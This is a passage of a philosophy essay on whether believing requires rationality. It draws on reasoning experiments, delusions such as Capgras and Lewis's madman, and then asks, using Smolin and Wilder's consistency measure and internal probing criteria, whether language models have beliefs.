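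What people say when corrected is part of their policy, though, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems apply to it too. Perhaps the boy makes mistakes because he enjoys apologising. A correction can also change what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann consider influences ranging from manipulative advertisements to forced brain surgery. If a man buys something after seeing a manipulative advertisement, he may now want it and be acting rationally, or he may want what he always wanted and the advertisement has overridden his judgement. Both interpretations fit everything he does before and after seeing it.

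People nevertheless often agree about what others want and when they have made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. They call these "normative assumptions" because the assumptions concern which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Davidson had earlier described how interpreters use such assumptions. On his account, we begin by supposing that other people are much like us, who want warmth, love, security and success and try to avoid pain, and we revise this as evidence builds up.

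Armstrong and Mindermann compare their first theorem with David Hume's argument that no description of how things are implies, on its own, how they ought to be. But an assumption that does not follow from someone's behaviour can still be true, so whether somebody has made a mistake need not be subjective. The man in the canteen belongs to the same species as his interpreters, has a similar brain and needs food as they do. These facts make it more likely that he enjoys cake than that he has spent his life avoiding what he likes. If part of the meaning of "want" is also that people tend to pursue what they want, then somebody who says that the man really wants salad is mistaken, not just unusual in their outlook.

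Assumptions settle less when people only partly share them. The psychologist Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Even two interpreters from the same town might disagree about how much a woman values a bottle of wine. Suppose she offers 20 dollars for it after writing down a low number, but would have offered 30 after writing down a high one. One interpreter says that she values it at 30 and the low number misled her, while the other says that she values it at 20 and a high number would have misled her. An interpretivist can accept that there may be no fact about which of them is right. A representational realist will expect some state of her brain to settle it, but would first have to say which influences on her offer are part of her desire for the wine and which only interfere with it.

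## What human reasoning errors and delusions show

Psychologists who study reasoning face the same problem as the customer at the lemonade stand. A wrong answer may come from a slip, an unusual reading of the question or a defect in reasoning. Unlike the customer, they can ask hundreds of people the same question, then reword it to test these explanations. Critics of the rationality constraint have appealed to the best-known results of this work, Wason's selection task and the Linda problem. They have also appealed to delusions, in which people seem to believe things against all the evidence.

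### Four cards

The British psychologist Peter Wason introduced the selection task in 1966. In the version that Smithies and colleagues describe, four cards show A, B, 1 and 2. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Subjects have to say which cards they must turn over to check the rule that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 1 on the other.

Only a card with an A and a number other than 1 would break the rule. So subjects need to turn over the A, which might have the wrong number on its back, and the 2, which might have an A. The 1 doesn't matter, because the rule lets any letter go with a 1. Most people see that they need the A, but they overlook the 2, and many choose the 1 instead. *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (Stich, 1985) describes a similar experiment by Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird in which only five of 128 university students got the right answer.

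Choosing just the A and the 1 would be a mistake even if these students took "if" to mean "if and only if", because any of the four cards could then break the rule. The students' later reactions suggest that they understood the rule. Wason and Johnson-Laird asked some who had picked only the equivalent of the A to uncover the equivalent of the 2 as well, and it broke the rule. Many agreed that this made the rule false but still insisted that they had needed to see only the card they first picked.

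People can do much better when the rule is about something familiar. When the rule was that a sealed envelope must have a 5d (five old pence) stamp, 22 of 24 people chose correctly, though Griggs and Cox soon called such improvements "elusive". *The Wason Selection Task*, a meta-analysis of hundreds of experiments, confirms that people tend to overlook a card that could falsify the rule, and lists 15 theories of why they do. According to one theory, which Marco Ragni and his colleagues tested against 228 experiments, people intuitively choose the cards that match the rule and look for counterexamples only when they deliberate (Khemlani, 2018, *50 years of the selection task*).

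### Linda the bank teller

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested one of the simplest laws of probability. For any two claims A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(B),

because B is true whenever A and B are both true. They told 142 students about Linda, who is 31, single, bright and outspoken. She studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear protests. The students had to say whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, 85% chose the feminist bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

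Tversky and Kahneman attributed this error to the representativeness heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how probable something is by how well it fits a typical case. Linda sounds more like a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. When other students ranked a longer list of descriptions by how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each group, their rankings almost exactly matched the rankings by probability.

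The researchers then looked for more charitable interpretations. The students might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. People have less reason to read it that way when they rate each statement on a scale, but 82% still rated the feminist bank teller higher. When the plain statement called Linda a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement, 57% still made the mistake.

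Doctors made the same kind of mistake about patients. In one question, a woman had a blood clot in her lung, which often causes shortness of breath but hardly ever partial paralysis. Doctors tended to rank "shortness of breath and partial paralysis" as more likely than "partial paralysis". Across five such questions, they made the error 91% of the time on average. When the researchers asked 62 doctors whether they had assumed that a listed symptom was the patient's only one, 60 said they had not, so that assumption can't explain the error.

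Or perhaps most people take "probable" to mean something like "plausible". To test this, Tversky and Kahneman designed a game that didn't use the word. A die with four green faces and two red ones would be rolled twenty times, and players would win $25 if the sequence they had chosen came up. One choice was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence can't come up without the shorter one, but it looks more typical of a mostly green die. 65% of the students who played for real money chose the longer sequence.

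Other changes helped more. In a question about a health survey, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men of any age who had had one. When the question asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made this error. The figure fell to 11% among students who first estimated how many of the men were over 55.

Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, repeated the simplest version of the Linda problem with students in California. Fewer of them made the mistake than in the original study, and fewer still did when a right answer earned $4 or when they could discuss the problem in small groups.

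| Version of the Linda problem | Share making the error | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 85% | Tversky and Kahneman |
| Choose which statement to bet on, if a win would pay $10 | 56% | Tversky and Kahneman |
| Rate both statements, after several statistics courses | 36% | Tversky and Kahneman |
| Choose the more probable statement | 58% | Charness and colleagues |
| The same, with $4 for a right answer | 33% | Charness and colleagues |
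| The same, with $4 and discussion in threes | 10% | Charness and colleagues |

These figures suggest that many people can see the right answer but don't look for it unless something prompts them to. But a third of the students who answered alone got it wrong even when they stood to gain by being right.

Asking about numbers of people doesn't always remove the effect. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) asked 1,032 people about "100 people like Linda". One group estimated that about 10 of the 100 were bank tellers, and another that about 19 were bank tellers and feminists. Changing the wording to "bank tellers and are feminists" made no difference, which counts against the suggestion that people take "and" to include anyone who is either. But the effect did not appear in a parallel question about James,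 a bohemian who might be a Republican and an artist. The experiment is evidence that resemblance raises people's estimates, but it doesn't show anyone contradicting themselves either, because different people estimated the two numbers.

### Cohen's defence of human competence

The British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in *Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?* (1981) that no experiment could reveal a fault in people's underlying ability to reason. In his view, the only evidence for which ways of reasoning are correct is people's intuitions about particular inferences. A theory of how people *ought* to reason systematises these intuitions as simply as possible and sets aside a few that don't fit, much as physicists accept the gas laws despite small departures from them.

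A psychologist who wants to describe people's ability to reason has to systematise the same intuitions as the logician, in the same way. Cohen concluded that the psychologist's theory and the logician's must coincide. If people turned out to have a different ability, their intuitions would be different too, and logicians would have to revise their account of correct reasoning. He accepted that people often reason badly, but thought that their mistakes could only be performance errors. The American linguist Noam Chomsky had drawn a similar distinction for language. People say ungrammatical things when they are distracted or lose track of a sentence, but this doesn't show that they have the wrong grammar for their own dialect.

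Some of Tversky and Kahneman's results fit this account. When they showed a group of doctors their errors, most were surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers. On reflection, the doctors' intuitions agreed with the laws of probability. But of 58 students who read a correct argument about Linda and an argument from resemblance, 65% found the second more convincing.

Stich answered Cohen by extending the comparison with grammar. French, English and Korean speakers have different linguistic competences, and even speakers of one language have different dialects, so Stich saw no reason to assume that everyone has the same competence in reasoning. Cohen suggested that it might be innate, but Stich thought only evidence could settle this, and that the experiments made large individual differences very plausible.

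If people's competences do differ, Cohen's method yields several theories of correct reasoning and no way to choose between them. He could say that each is correct for the person who has it, but then a bad inference would be correct for anyone who found it natural. He could instead side with the majority, but many people think a coin is more likely to land heads after five tails in a row, and they would be wrong even if everyone agreed with them.

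Stich's alternative, worked out with the psychologist Richard Nisbett, was to compare people's reasoning with the principles that experts accept after careful reflection. Many educated people find some statistical principles hard to believe at first, but sensible ones distrust their own intuitions when they learn what statisticians think. On this view, ordinary people's mistakes about probability are no more surprising than their mistakes about physics. The view also gives a reason to expect education to help, as statistics courses apparently did with the Linda problem.

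The appeal to experts is a better explanation of why we criticise certain inferences than of what makes them bad, since experts can be wrong too. But it is enough to answer Cohen, because an experiment can show that a person's competence is defective as long as something other than their own intuitions can count against their reasoning. Smithies and colleagues could think of no current research programme in the psychology of reasoning that denies that people make competence errors by the standards of logic and probability theory.

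Neither side doubted that the subjects had beliefs. Stich pointed out that the students in the card experiment understood the instructions, plainly believed that they needed to see certain cards, and vigorously defended their choice. It would be odd to deny that they believed this just because their choice was wrong. This is strong evidence for one part of his case against Dennett, that perfect rationality can't be a condition for having beliefs.

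### Pessimists and optimists

Pessimists about human reasoning, including Kahneman, Tversky and their colleague Paul Slovic, think that people rely on shortcuts instead of the rules of logic and probability. One shortcut is to judge by resemblance, which often works, since somebody in a police uniform usually is a police officer. But this method ignores the fact that adding a detail to a description can never make it more probable. On this view, the error comes from the method itself and will recur whenever the description that fits better is the less probable one.

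Optimists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Gerd Gigerenzer think the experiments present problems in a form that human minds did not evolve to handle. People do well on the selection task when the rule is about cheating. For example, if the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, most people know to check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's glass. Cosmides and Tooby argued that people have a mental module, or specialised mechanism, that evolved to detect cheats. They also argued that our minds are adapted to reason with natural frequencies, which are counts of actual cases.

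A medical test shows how such counts can help. Suppose that one person in 1,000 has a disease, that the test always detects it, and that 5% of healthy people test positive by mistake. In natural frequencies, the one sick person in 1,000 tests positive, and so do about 50 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 1 in 51 chance, or 2%, of being ill, though many people would guess that illness is very likely. Counting makes the answer easier to see, but not obvious to everyone, as the title of *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* shows.

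Optimists and pessimists about human rationality often disagree more about emphasis than about the facts. Stich describes a species of toad that can learn from one bad experience not to eat a noxious millipede, but will keep swallowing small metal pellets rolled past it until it is full. An optimist would emphasize that the toad learns to avoid the millipede, while a pessimist would emphasize that it keeps eating the pellets. Rysiew (2008), in *Rationality Disputes*, adds that a way of forming beliefs can be reliable without following general rules of logic. Success in ordinary life is therefore poor evidence that people are logical, and failure on laboratory reasoning tasks is poor evidence that most of their beliefs are false.

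Both camps accept that people make systematic errors and also reason well across a wide range of cases. Kahneman and Tversky said that the mental short cuts they described often lead to reasonable judgements. Optimists admit that modern life poses many problems unlike those they think our minds evolved to handle. Theories that distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking also allow for both error and good reasoning. Consistent with these theories, Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, found that adults made fewer conjunction errors about people, but not about draws of poker chips, when they had to think aloud.

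The experiments also depend on people reasoning fairly well. A student's answer about Linda is evidence of a fallacy only if the student read the description, knew what a bank teller was and tried to answer the question. Marshall and Meins report that children under ten make the conjunction error about people's characters at the rate expected from guessing, and that a description of the person doesn't affect their answers. From about ten, children respond to the description much as adults do. It is natural to say that an adult who makes the error wrongly believes Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. It is harder to say that a six-year-old who answers at random believes anything about the probabilities. A consistent mistake is better evidence of what someone believes than a random answer, even though the random answer is more often right.

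The findings raise a further difficulty for Lewis, who thought that everyday psychology determines how rational something must be to have beliefs. The card and Linda experiments surprise most people, which suggests that we are less rational than everyday psychology assumes. If we had to be as rational as it assumes in order to have beliefs, we might not have any. But Lewis required only a *near enough* fit with everyday psychology, and none of these errors is large enough to stop us from predicting people's actions from their beliefs.

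### A husband who says his wife is an imposter

People with the Capgras delusion say that an imposter has replaced somebody close to them, usually a spouse or other relative. People with the Cotard delusion say that they are dead. Each delusion concerns a single topic, and the person may think sensibly about everything else.

Strange experiences probably play a part in the Capgras delusion. The psychologists Hadyn Ellis and Andrew Young proposed in 1990 that Capgras patients recognise faces normally but no longer have the emotional response that familiar faces produce. If a man's wife looks exactly like his wife but feels like a stranger, he has some basis for thinking she is an imposter. Brendan Maher had argued in the 1970s that delusions are reasonable responses to such experiences. Smithies and colleagues reply that a brain injury would explain the experience far better than an abduction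 would. Some patients with damage to the front of the brain also lack this emotional response but don't think their relatives are imposters. Many researchers therefore suspect that Capgras patients have a second fault, in how they evaluate the idea.

Smithies and colleagues set out the resulting puzzle as three claims that cannot all be true:

- Delusions are beliefs.
- If delusions are beliefs, they fail to meet even a minimal standard of rationality.
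- All beliefs meet a minimal standard of rationality.

The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti rejects the last claim. She holds that delusions are beliefs because they play many of the same roles as other beliefs. Patients assert them with apparent sincerity, and some defend them with evidence or become angry with the supposed imposter. Patients also draw conclusions from their delusions. A man with the Cotard delusion who was visiting South Africa reasoned that since he was dead and it was very hot, he must be in hell.

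Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft keep the requirement that beliefs be rational and deny that delusions are beliefs. They think the patient imagines that his wife is an imposter and mistakes this for believing it. This would explain why many patients show no concern for the missing spouse and seem content to live with the replacement. A man who only imagined that his wife had been abducted would have no reason to call the police. The account works less well for patients who attack the supposed imposter, since people seldom attack others because of something they have imagined.

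Inaction is also weaker evidence against belief than it seems. A man who believed that his wife was an imposter might keep quiet because he had learned that talking about it gets him taken to hospital, or because he liked the supposed imposter well enough. An interpreter could test this by seeing whether he avoids her when he thinks nobody is watching, or asks an old friend for news of his real wife. If he never does anything like this, only his words support ascribing the belief to him.

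Schwitzgebel suggests that such cases are "in-between", with no definite answer to whether the patient believes what he says. An interpretivist can easily accept this, and can also say that a patient who locks his bedroom door against the woman he calls an imposter believes that she is one, while a patient who shares a bed with her does not quite believe it. A representational realist will expect the state that produces the patient's words to determine a more definite answer, but would need to know which causal connections make that state a belief rather than something he imagines.

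Bortolotti thinks that delusions differ only in degree from superstition, prejudice and self-deception. Some experiments that Stich describes support her. The psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and their colleagues asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them invented scores. Afterwards they revealed that the scores were false and showed each person the instruction sheet that had assigned them to succeed or fail. People still went on judging their ability at the task by the scores they had been given.

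This continuity makes delusions less useful as an argument against the constraint. Smithies and colleagues argue that if the standard is high enough for delusions to fail it, ordinary prejudices probably fail it too, so the case against the constraint doesn't need delusions. If the standard is low enough for prejudices to pass, delusions may pass as well. They add that Bortolotti counts a state as a belief only if it is connected to evidence, action and other beliefs. Not just any connection could count. If evidence of his wife's identity only made the patient sneeze, nobody would call his delusion sensitive to evidence. So Bortolotti's own test seems to require a little rationality.

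### Lewis's madman

Smithies and colleagues defend the constraint against the evidence, then attack it with an imaginary case from Lewis. Lewis described a madman whose pain lacks the usual causes and effects. Moderate exercise on an empty stomach causes the pain, which makes him think about mathematics, cross his legs and snap his fingers rather than groan. Lewis thought this man could still be in pain.

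Smithies and colleagues start their Continuity Argument from real Capgras patients, whose delusions vary greatly in how far they affect what the patients do. They hold that all these patients believe what they say. We usually take a sincere assertion to settle what someone believes. In their view, this is because a sincere assertion expresses a feeling of conviction, and anyone disposed to feel convinced of something believes it.

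Smithies and colleagues then imagine a patient with "super-Capgras", who feels utterly convinced that an imposter has replaced his wife whenever he thinks about it. His conviction has no intelligible basis in evidence and plays no rational part in his reasoning, his actions or even his speech. His behaviour makes no sense to an observer, but it seems obvious to him that she is an imposter. They conclude that he believes it, although the belief isn't even minimally rational.

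Smithies and colleagues next extend the madness to everything the man believes, and then to everyone like him. Lewis could accept that a single madman has beliefs. He thought a person's state could be a belief because states of that physical kind play the role of belief in most members of the person's species. But this gives no grounds for ascribing beliefs to a species in which everyone is mad, or to a solitary mad Martian with no species. Smithies and colleagues find it arbitrary to deny that these creatures have beliefs. It also seems strange that whether somebody is in pain, or believes himself a fool, should depend on what happens inside other people. Lewis agreed, but saw no better option for a theory that defines mental states by their causal roles.

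The argument depends on whether the super-Capgras patient, at the far end of the series, really has a belief. The continuity matters less than the name suggests. There may be no sharp line between a Capgras patient and a creature with no beliefs at all, just as a man can go bald one hair at a time without any single hair making the difference. But a defender of the constraint can accept a vague boundary, as Lewis's version does.

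### Belief as a feeling of conviction

Saying that he does requires accepting that feeling convinced is enough for believing, whatever effects the feeling has. Smithies and colleagues accept this. They argue that we know from our own case what conviction feels like, without relying on any theory of what it causes, and can therefore imagine the feeling without its usual effects. If they are right, "belief", unlike "gluon", doesn't get its whole meaning from a theory.

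The view also has awkward consequences in ordinary cases. Schwitzgebel imagines Juliet, a philosophy professor who sincerely affirms that all races are equally intelligent but whose spontaneous reactions and judgements of particular people are consistently racist. He thinks there is no determinate answer to whether she believes what she affirms. Smithies and colleagues say that she does, because otherwise nobody could explain why she keeps asserting it, and that she also has conflicting beliefs. But ascribing the belief in equality to her does little to help an interpreter predict how she will mark a black student's essay.

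It is also unclear what makes the madman's feeling a conviction about his *wife*. An ordinary husband's thoughts are about his wife partly because he sees her, remembers her and talks to her. Smithies and colleagues suggest that how a conviction feels helps to determine what it is about, perhaps together with causal links to the world, but they leave the details to a future theory of content. If Davidson was right that a belief gets its content from its place among many others, a creature with no sensible connections between its thoughts would feel convinced, but of nothing definite. People sometimes wake from a dream feeling certain they have solved a problem, then find there was no solution or even a clear problem.

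An interpretivist can therefore agree that the madman is conceivable but deny that he has beliefs, because no set of beliefs makes better sense of his behaviour than any other. Even an ideal interpreter would have nothing to ascribe. Smithies and colleagues answer that this confuses what is true with what anyone can find out. We understand rival theories about the origin of the universe even if we can't tell which is correct, and the madman might likewise have beliefs that we can't discover.

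But the interpretivist's point goes beyond our inability to discover his beliefs. In one version of the story, his conviction has no effects in his psychology, so he could not remember it, notice it or use it to answer his own question about what he thinks. It is hard to see how things could still "seem evident" to him as they do to somebody who is convinced. In the other version, the conviction has bizarre effects, and more might be going on in his mind than an observer could make out. This version is harder to dismiss, because he could at least notice his own conviction.

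Most representational realists would have to agree with the interpretivist about the solitary Martian, since they too require a belief to play the right causal role. So the madman refutes the constraint only for people who already find it plausible that beliefs are feelings or dispositions to have them. He gives everyone else a reason to ask whether conviction and belief can occur separately.

### Rational beliefs and rational believers

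The experiments show that having beliefs does not require perfect rationality, unless people have no beliefs at all. They are also strong evidence against a weaker requirement, which allows slips but demands a faultless underlying competence. Someone could defend the weaker requirement by letting each person's own intuitions decide what is rational for them, but would then have to accept as rational the gambler's belief that a run of tails makes heads more likely.

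Delusions threaten a different version of the rationality requirement, on which every belief must be fairly rational. If the patient who locks his door against his wife believes that she is an imposter, this version is false or its standard is very low. But Davidson and Lewis require only that a person be rational enough on the whole, and the psychologists Tony Stone and Andy Young describe Capgras patients as having "an island of irrationality within a sea of rationality". A man who thinks that an imposter has replaced his wife still knows what his wife looks like, what dinner is and where the kitchen is.

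All of this evidence is consistent with a minimal rationality constraint on whole persons, and with Lewis's version for whole species. Smithies and colleagues say that the evidence fits such a constraint rather well, but evidence can fit a constraint without supporting it. If every student on a course has good eyesight, it doesn't follow that the course requires it. Similarly, all human beings may be rational enough to meet some minimum even if meeting it isn't part of what "belief" means.

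## Language models: known mechanisms and inconsistent answers

Anyone who has a large language model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, can record every step of its computation. Nobody can yet trace a student's wrong answer about Linda neuron by neuron in this way. The model turns each token of a text into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. In each layer, information moves from earlier tokens to later ones, and the final list determines how likely each possible next token is. Researchers can also change any of these numbers and observe the effect on the output.

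We can record every step of a language model's computation without understanding how the model works. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) calculate in *Where is the Mind?* that at the 101st token of a text, Llama 3 70B's next prediction draws on 64,000 links to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers, and the leading models are much larger. But the doubt that a system with a mechanistic explanation has beliefs requires only that a complete explanation exists, whether or not anyone can follow it. Apparent irrationality is another reason to doubt that language models have beliefs, because a model may answer a question one way and contradict itself when someone rewords the question.

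### Failures that an able model should not make

Suppose a student does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anyone else's. The tutor will begin to suspect that she cheated or memorised the answers. Grzankowski and colleagues call the same reasoning about language models the robustness strategy. It has three steps:

1. If a model has some cognitive capacity, it should do well at every type of task for which that capacity is enough.
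2. The model fails at a task of this type.
3. So we should be less confident that it has the capacity, because the capacity is no longer the best explanation of the tasks it gets right.

The conclusion follows only if nothing else explains the failure equally well. For example, earlier models often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model may receive this word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so it has no direct access to the letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a limit of perception, which would make the mistake a failure of performance rather than competence. This diagnosis can be tested, because it implies that a model will have trouble with spelling but not with counting the people in a story.

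The strawberry question has since become a poor test for another reason. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that by November 2025 the most advanced models answered it correctly when asked directly, though slight variations could still produce wrong answers. Google's Gemini got it wrong when the word was misspelled with an extra "r" and a confusing parenthesis was added. The paper also presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on the question itself. If so, a correct answer is weak evidence that a model can count letters.

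*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that some smaller models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families scored close to the 33% expected from guessing when asked to count letters. If a model's early layers encode the information it needs and its later layers suppress that information, as the paper's title suggests, then its mistake is almost literally a performance error.

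Critics of language models often suspect that a model has seen a task during training, and test this with slightly altered versions. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that these critics should say how different a new task has to be. The card experiment with envelopes and stamps suggested that human reasoning also depends on familiarity.

Other failures resemble human ones. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know the Ark was Noah's. Early and smaller models often did the same. Models made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a car crash kills a boy's father, and the surgeon about to operate on the boy says, "That boy is my son." The traditional answer is that the surgeon is his mother. By 2024 users had found that models gave this answer even when the riddle said that the *mother* had died, or stressed that the surgeon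 was a man. One commentator concluded that AI was still only regurgitating. Grzankowski and colleagues think the models, like people asked about Moses, may have jumped too quickly from a familiar question to a learned answer.

Step 1 also depends on how finely one defines the capacity. People usually feel uncomfortable when they meet evidence against their beliefs, and some philosophers make this discomfort part of their account of belief. On that account, a model that lacked it would have no beliefs, however well it reasoned. On a very coarse definition, a simple chess computer has beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that critics can't say which departures from human performance matter until they have defined the capacity.

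Taken literally, step 1 would show that most of Wason's students could not reason. But a weaker version is hard to reject. On this version, ascribing a belief or skill to a model is less useful the more often the model fails at tasks the belief or skill should help with, and the fewer of these failures have a separate explanation. Applying it requires measuring how consistent a model's answers are with one another across many questions, not just citing a few famous mistakes.

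### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026) devised such a measure in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked whether an observer could infer a single degree of belief from some of a model's answers about a case and use it to predict the others. They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. The first domain used medical profiles of real Americans, who might or might not have chronic kidney disease. The second used transcripts of unfinished games of Werewolf, in which players with hidden roles try to work out who the werewolves are. The third used social science experiments, and the unknown was which of two groups would score higher on average.

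Each model answered 16 prompts about every case. For three of them, it estimated how likely something was, such as the patient having the disease. It gave the estimate once as a number, once by choosing from five phrases between "very unlikely" and "very likely", and once by picking a range of percentages. For the other 13, it made a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

Twelve of these decisions came in matched sets of three. Suppose a bet pays *r* points if the patient has the disease and costs one point if not. If the probability of disease is *p*, accepting the bet is worth *pr* − (1 − *p*) points on average, so it is worth accepting when

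*p* > 1/(*r* + 1).

With *r* = 4, the threshold is 20%. A second prompt in the set told the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. A third described missing a case as four times as bad as screening a healthy person, which implies the same threshold. Smolin and Wilder used thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%. A model that gives the patient a 25% chance of disease should therefore say yes at the first three thresholds and no at the last, however the prompt describes the choice.

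### Why the link had to be restricted

An interpreter who may connect beliefs to answers in any way can give a trivial interpretation that fits a single degree of belief to any set of answers. For example, thirteen yes-or-no decisions have 2¹³, or 8,192, possible combinations. The interpreter could divide the range from 0 to 1 into 8,192 slices, assign each slice to one combination, and say that the model's degree of belief lay in the slice that matched its decisions.

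Predicting answers that the interpreter hasn't seen is a stricter test, but it isn't enough either. A model might recommend screening for patients it gives a 30% chance of being ill, but not for those it gives a 10% or 80% chance. A sufficiently flexible formula could fit this pattern and predict new recommendations perfectly, yet nobody would say that the model was acting on a belief that the patient was ill.

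Smolin and Wilder therefore required the chance of a "yes" to rise with the degree of belief, *z*. For each decision they used the formula

logit P(yes) = α + β logit(*z*), with β > 0,

where logit(*x*) is the logarithm of the odds, *x*/(1 − *x*). The numbers α and β can differ from one prompt to another. A large β means that the model switches sharply from no to yes, and the switch comes where logit(*z*) = −α/β. They also assumed that the probability a model states is *z* on average, with some random scatter. Finally, once *z* is fixed, the answers must be independent of one another, so *z* has to account for everything they have in common.

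For each model and domain, the researchers fitted the formula to about 320 cases, used 80 more to decide when to stop fitting, and tested it on the remaining 100. On the test cases, they inferred *z* from the three probability answers and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They measured success by concordance and R². Concordance is how often the prediction correctly ranks two cases that the model answered differently; guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. R² is the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions account for.

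For the most capable models, concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95 and R² was 60% to 90%. Weaker models did much worse, and scores broadly followed general ability. Allowing each case two hidden numbers instead of one, or a more flexible link, did not noticeably improve the results.

The strongest models also passed harder versions of the test. Smolin and Wilder fitted the link using two of the three ways of describing the choice and predicted decisions under the third, then did the same with the three domains. For the best models, predictions stayed accurate even when both the description and the domain were new, with an R² of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Separate habits for kidney patients and werewolves could not have produced this result, so ascribing the belief groups the cases in the way Bennett asked for.

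Weaker models often had different thresholds for equivalent choices. Many needed to be more confident to accept a bet than to follow the matching instruction about probability. Smolin and Wilder point out that this could be either irrationality or a dislike of risk. These differences had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they examined in detail. For the best models, asking only for a probability recovered over 90% of the predictive success that came from using all the other answers.

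### What prediction leaves open

Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. Even a hospital's risk calculator would score almost perfectly in the kidney domain, because it computes one number from a patient's age, weight and blood pressure, and a few lines of code could compare that number with any threshold. The test measures how consistently a system uses a degree of belief, not how much else it can do with it. Unlike the calculator, the language model can read a profile, a game transcript or a description of an experiment, and take instructions about bets or costs in ordinary English.

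The test also assumes that a model's reports match its beliefs rather than reversing them. As with Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner, the answers alone can't rule out a model that believes the opposite of what it says and acts perversely on those beliefs. The prompts supply the aims, so the results provide little evidence about the models' own aims. Each unknown had only two possible values, and each decision was separate, whereas a person's beliefs guide long series of actions.

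Even so, Smolin and Wilder's results are evidence that language models have stable dispositions to act, at least for simple decisions. Goldstein and Levinstein had found strong evidence that the models represent the world internally, but inconclusive evidence that they have such dispositions.

### Looking for the belief inside

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recommended looking inside the model instead. An economist can find out what people believe by offering them money for accurate forecasts, but a language model can't receive the money and may not want it. Smolin and Wilder's points don't solve this problem, because they show whether a model applies the payoffs, not whether it cares about them. Researchers know far more about a model's internal states than about a person's, so Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four criteria for counting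 an internal state as belief-like. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy.** The state should mostly mark true sentences as true on settled matters that the model could be expected to know, such as the capital of France. Otherwise it could not help to explain why the model does so well.
- **Coherence.** It should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" like "the dog is to the left of the cup", and should not mark both a sentence and its negation as true.
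- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading the state should work for cities, numbers and job applicants.
- **Use.** The model should rely on the state in deciding what to write. If researchers change the state that marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, the model's advice for a rainy day should get worse.

Researchers look for such states with probes. A probe is a small program that receives some of the model's internal numbers, but not the text, and learns to predict whether a sentence the model has read is true. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that predicted this with high accuracy, but the sentences they used contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected something other than truth that correlated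 with it in the original sentences.

Coherence alone is also too weak, because many properties behave consistently. Herrmann and Levinstein's examples include what most Westerners believe. They also cited weak evidence against uniformity, since the internal direction that separates true from false seemed to differ between positive and negative sentences about cities. Friedman and Duede (2026) report in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that later researchers found one direction that works generally and another that depends on whether the sentence contains a negation.

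Each criterion can be compared with what Smolin and Wilder measured from the outside:

| Criterion | Herrmann and Levinstein's internal test | Smolin and Wilder's behavioural test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right on settled matters | No counterpart, since a model could be consistently wrong and pass |
| Coherence | Rewording a sentence leaves the state unchanged | One number fits the model's reports, bets and other decisions |
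| Uniformity | One way of reading the state works for every subject | A link fitted in two domains predicts answers in a third |
| Use | Changing the state changes what the model writes | Reports predict decisions, though nobody intervenes on the cause |

The two approaches could disagree about a model that passes the behavioural test but has no uniform internal state. Herrmann and Levinstein said that if no state met their criteria, ascribing beliefs would probably not be very useful. Smolin and Wilder's results make this hard to maintain, because their ascriptions predict answers whether or not the models have such a state. A representational realist can still deny that the ascriptions are true. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many accounts of belief don't require internal representations. They defend uniformity partly because researchers could not do much with a state that they had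 to find separately for each sentence.

Friedman and Duede think that even probes that work can miss the difference between belief and acceptance. A lawyer may accept for a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. Her acceptance guides what she says and has to be consistent, so it might meet all four criteria. Philosophers distinguish the two states by changing the circumstances. Belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts, whereas acceptance varies with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers must observe behaviour in many contexts.

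Smolin and Wilder's prompts partly do this by varying the relative penalty for a missed case from two to nineteen. A single degree of belief still predicted the best models' decisions. It should have predicted them less well if the models had merely accepted whatever suited the stakes.

### Playing a part and changing one's mind

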